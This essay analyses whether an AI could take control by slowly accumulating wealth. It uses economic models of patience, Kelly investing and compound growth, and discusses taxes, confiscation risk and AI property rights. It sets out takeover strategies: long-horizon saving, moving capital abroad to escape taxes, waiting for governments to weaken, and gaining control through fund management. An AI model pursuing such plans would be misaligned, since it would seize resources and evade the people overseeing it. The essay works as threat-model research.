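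## Could a patient AI gain control by saving and investing?

If it could own property, an AI that wanted to control the world's resources could try to do so by spending less than people do, reinvesting its returns and waiting for its share of the world's wealth to grow. This would be less risky than a power grab, and the AI could still attempt one later, with more wealth to use. Whether the plan could work depends on how wealth accumulates over very long periods and on whether governments would let an AI keep what it earned.

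### Ramsey's conjecture

Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that society would eventually divide into patient households that owned all the capital and impatient households that owned none. Capital here means machines, buildings and everything else except labour that helps produce goods. In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) proved a version of Ramsey's suggestion for an economy in which households live forever, earn the same wages and differ in patience.

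The proof compares each household's discount rate with the return on capital. Suppose capital returns 4% a year, and three households discount the future at 1%, 3% and 5%. $100 saved today becomes $104 next year. The household with the 5% rate values that $104 at about $99 today, so it would rather spend the $100. It runs down its capital to nothing and then lives on its wages. The other two households value the $104 at more than $100, so they save.

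As they save, capital becomes more plentiful and each extra machine adds less to output, so the return falls. Once it drops below 3%, the second household starts to spend its capital too. The return settles at 1%, where the most patient household has no reason to add to its capital or spend it. By then it owns all the capital. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that the economy reaches this state from any starting point, and that the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time.

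The result depends on the strong assumptions that nobody taxes or confiscates capital and that households cannot borrow against their future wages. If they could borrow, the impatient households would end up owing most of those wages to the patient one. The result also assumes that everyone earns the same return. If an AI with a discount rate of 1% could only use a bank account that paid 2%, while a person with a discount rate of 3% could earn 7%, the person would have more reason to save.

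In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin find that less patient households can also keep some capital in the long run if new households keep entering the economy with no wealth. The growing workforce keeps capital scarce, so the return can stay high enough for these households to go on saving.

The relevant discount rate includes the hazard rate, so an AI that expected to be replaced soon and valued only what it could spend itself would be among the first to run out of capital. An AI that only wanted paperclips to exist could leave its savings to a successor or a trust, so it would need to discount only for the chance that the recipient failed to buy paperclips.

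### Saving and risk-taking

Becker's economy contains no risk, but in real markets an AI's fortune would also depend on how much risk it took. Blume and Easley (1992) studied investors who all save the same share of their wealth but choose different assets. Those who invest to maximise the average logarithm of their wealth, as the Kelly rule recommends, eventually own nearly all the wealth.

Take the earlier example of a risky asset that returns an average of 4 percentage points more than a safe one, with a standard deviation of 20%, and let the safe asset return 2% a year. If an investor always keeps a share x of its wealth in the risky asset, its wealth grows in the long run at about

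2% + 4% × x − 2% × x²

The last term is half the variance of the investor's returns. Fluctuations slow compound growth because an investor that loses 50% needs a gain of 100% to recover. The table applies the formula to agents with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

| Risk aversion (γ) | Share of wealth in the risky asset | Long-run growth before spending |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 3.5% |
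| 1 | 100% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 200%, half of it borrowed | 2% |
| 0.33 | 300%, two-thirds of it borrowed | −4% |

A nearly risk-neutral AI would borrow as much as lenders allowed and almost certainly go bankrupt. A very cautious AI would survive, but its wealth would grow more slowly than that of less cautious investors, though it could make up the difference by spending less. If an investor with risk aversion γ = 4 spends 1% of its wealth a year, its wealth grows by 1.9% a year, compared with 1% for an investor with γ = 1 that spends 3%.

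In Sandroni's (2000) model, investors choose how much to save. If they are equally patient and can bet on or insure against any event, those with accurate forecasts eventually dominate, whatever their attitudes to risk. Greater patience can compensate for worse forecasts. So an AI could grow rich without having a particular attitude to risk, but it would need to save heavily and avoid ruin.

### How long it would take

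Suppose an AI starts with a share s of the world's wealth, and its holdings grow faster than everyone else's by g a year, compounded continuously. The time until it owns half is

t = ln((1 − s) / s) / g

For an AI that starts with 0.01%, the logarithm is about 9.2. The AI needs about 460 years to reach half with an advantage of 2 percentage points a year, or about 46 years with an advantage of 20 points.

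| Starting share | 2 points faster | 5 points faster | 20 points faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 691 years | 276 years | 69 years |
| 0.01% | 461 years | 184 years | 46 years |
| 1% | 230 years | 92 years | 23 years |

Because the growth is exponential, multiplying the starting share by 100 saves less time than one might expect, and the AI's wealth would look modest for most of the period. With an advantage of 2 points, an AI that started with 0.01% would own about 1% after 230 years and 10% after 350.

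If everyone earns the same return, the AI can gain on other owners only by spending less. If they spend 3% of their wealth a year, the wealth of an AI that spends nothing grows at most 3 percentage points a year faster than theirs, and the gap is smaller if they also save some of their wages. A gap of 20 points would require much better investments, or an economy with returns so high that other owners could spend 20% of their wealth every year.

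### Capital in an automated economy

Returns might become that high if machines could do all the work. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel use this possibility to revive the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so when the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose.

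That correction would disappear if robots could use the hammers. Adding capital would then no longer lower its return much, so falling returns would not stop the patient household's saving as they do in Becker's economy. Less patient owners might keep getting richer too, but their share of total wealth would shrink. Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to those who started richest, saved the most, roughly followed the Kelly rule when investing, and could commit themselves and their heirs to continuing.

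An AI might be good at sticking to a plan to save. Trammell and Patel note that AIs may be much easier to bind to a policy than people, whose heirs often squander family fortunes. They also expect more wealth to go to trusts and foundations that spend slowly. American foundations must usually pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. A foundation that pays out the minimum grows by about 2% a year if its return is 7%, but it would grow by about 45% if its return were 50%, so the rule would barely slow its growth.

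An AI that started with little money would be at a disadvantage because large investors can buy stakes in private companies that small investors cannot. In the United States, private companies' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel advise people who want to catch up with the richest to take unusually large risks, although most who do so will go bust. A poor AI that cared only about its eventual share of the world would have the same reason to take such risks.

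*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* attributes to another essay the claim that everyone's capital will grow at the same rate, because everyone will have about equally good AI investment advisers. In that case, an AI that began with 0.01% of the world's wealth would still own 0.01% centuries later. But equal returns keep everyone's share fixed only if they all spend the same fraction of their wealth, and a patient AI could spend less.

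In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes the claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. If people kept earning a large part of the world's income as wages, they could keep saving, and an AI's share of wealth would grow more slowly.

An AI could also accumulate wealth without being patient. In a later interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel suggested that some people or AIs might value wealth for its own sake. An AI with that preference could reinvest nearly everything even if it discounted the future steeply, because holding the wealth would already benefit it.

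### Whether AIs or their owners would get rich

Trammell and Patel mostly assume that people will own the AIs and therefore what the AIs earn. A commenter on their essay objects that the AIs themselves will more likely end up with the capital. The comment cites *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024), which compares people in an AI economy to the landowning aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats began with most of the capital and political power, but lost their dominance within one or two centuries as new fortunes came from factories and railways.

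Beren mainly argues that owners cannot capture all the value that independent AIs create. A landlord who knew what a field would yield could charge a farmer nearly the whole surplus in rent, but he would not know how profitable a factory there might be, so an industrialist could keep much of the gain. AIs that understood new industries better than human investors could likewise keep part of the surplus and reinvest it.

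Even small losses of ownership would compound. If human owners lost 1% of their share in each round of investment, their share would halve after 69 rounds. If they lost 10%, it would halve after about seven. Beren thinks established owners capture less than half of new value today, and that faster growth would shorten the rounds. But he expects the whole transition to last decades or centuries, and people could become much richer during it even as their share shrank.

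Much of this disagreement depends on whether the AIs are independent. An industrialist could keep his profits because he was not the landlord's property. If a company owns an AI and everything it earns, the AI's successful investments enrich the company's shareholders. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly describes the default outcome as one in which a small fraction of people keep owning capital and earn a significant income from it after human wages disappear.

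AIs might gain control without ownership, though. Beren points out that a company's managers usually know far more about it than its shareholders and have much more say in what it does. An AI that managed a trillion-dollar fund could decide which companies to finance, while the profits went to pensioners. It would not have to wait 460 years for that position, but the owners could dismiss it if they noticed it pursuing its own goals.

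### Property law, taxes and confiscation

AI systems generally cannot own property today, so an AI that wanted to save would need a person, company or trust to hold its money. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving AIs many of the rights of adults, including self-ownership and the right to make contracts. Secure property rights would give an AI more reason to trust offers of payment, but they would also remove an obstacle to unlimited accumulation.

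Governments could restrict AI wealth without banning it. An extra yearly tax of 2% on AI holdings would cancel an advantage of 2 percentage points in yearly growth. Taxing everyone's wealth at the same rate would leave that advantage in place, because it would slow all fortunes equally. Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring individuals to spend a minimum share of their wealth, as foundations must, or capping inheritances. Governments have restricted long-lived fortunes before. One to two centuries ago, most Western countries abolished the fee tail, which kept land in a family by preventing heirs from selling it.

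Capital can move to avoid such rules. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new money in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return. Automated factories wouldn't need local workers, so they could operate wherever taxes were low, and perhaps eventually at sea or in space. A country that attracted them might grow too powerful for others to pressure.

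Trammell and Patel think an effective tax would need strong international coordination. They argue that redistribution could become easier in other respects, because a fully automated economy would not need to reward hard work. A commenter on their work doubts that people would keep control of the state once it no longer depended on them as workers, soldiers or officials. A patient AI might therefore do better to wait for governments to weaken than to challenge them while its fortune was small.

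The risk of confiscation is especially serious for a slow plan. If there is a 1% chance each year that a government or developer takes everything, the AI has about a 63% chance of keeping its fortune for 46 years, but only about a 1% chance of keeping it for 460 years. Spreading assets among several countries would help, unless those countries agreed to act together.

### Savings of a very cautious AI

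Forethought considers the worry that an AI might save the wages it earns for cooperating and gradually take control. It replies that the payments would be small, that developers would probably shut down AIs that used money suspiciously, and that risk-averse AIs would avoid the risky assets they would need to grow rich.

How much AIs could accumulate depends on their wages and on how many instances pool their savings. At a 5% return, an AI that saved 10 cents a day would have about $95,000 after a century, and a million instances would together have about $95 billion. But Forethought recommends paying up to thousands of times more than the minimum. If wages and savings were a thousand times higher, the pool would reach $95 trillion, so generous wages would make limits on saving more important.

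Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) would keep such an AI out of risky assets almost entirely. With the safe and risky assets described earlier, a CARA agent investing for a year puts about

0.04 / (α × 0.04) = 1 / α

dollars in the risky one. With α at 0.01, that is $100, whether the agent has $1,000 or $1 billion. The risky investment would add about $4 a year to its income on average.

Avoiding risky assets does not by itself stop a fortune from growing. If an AI spent nothing and earned the safe 2%, its wealth would grow one percentage point a year faster than that of investors who earned 4% and spent 3%. At that rate, its share of the world's wealth would take about 920 years to grow from 0.01% to half. Forethought's claim that caution makes a gradual takeover all but impossible therefore also depends on the AI having some other reason not to save everything.

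The danger of confiscation can give an AI a reason to spend rather than save. If saving $1,000 carried a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing it all, a risk-averse AI with α = 0.01 would rather spend the money immediately, even if saving successfully would bring it the whole world. A patient AI that was risk-neutral over resources would accept that risk.
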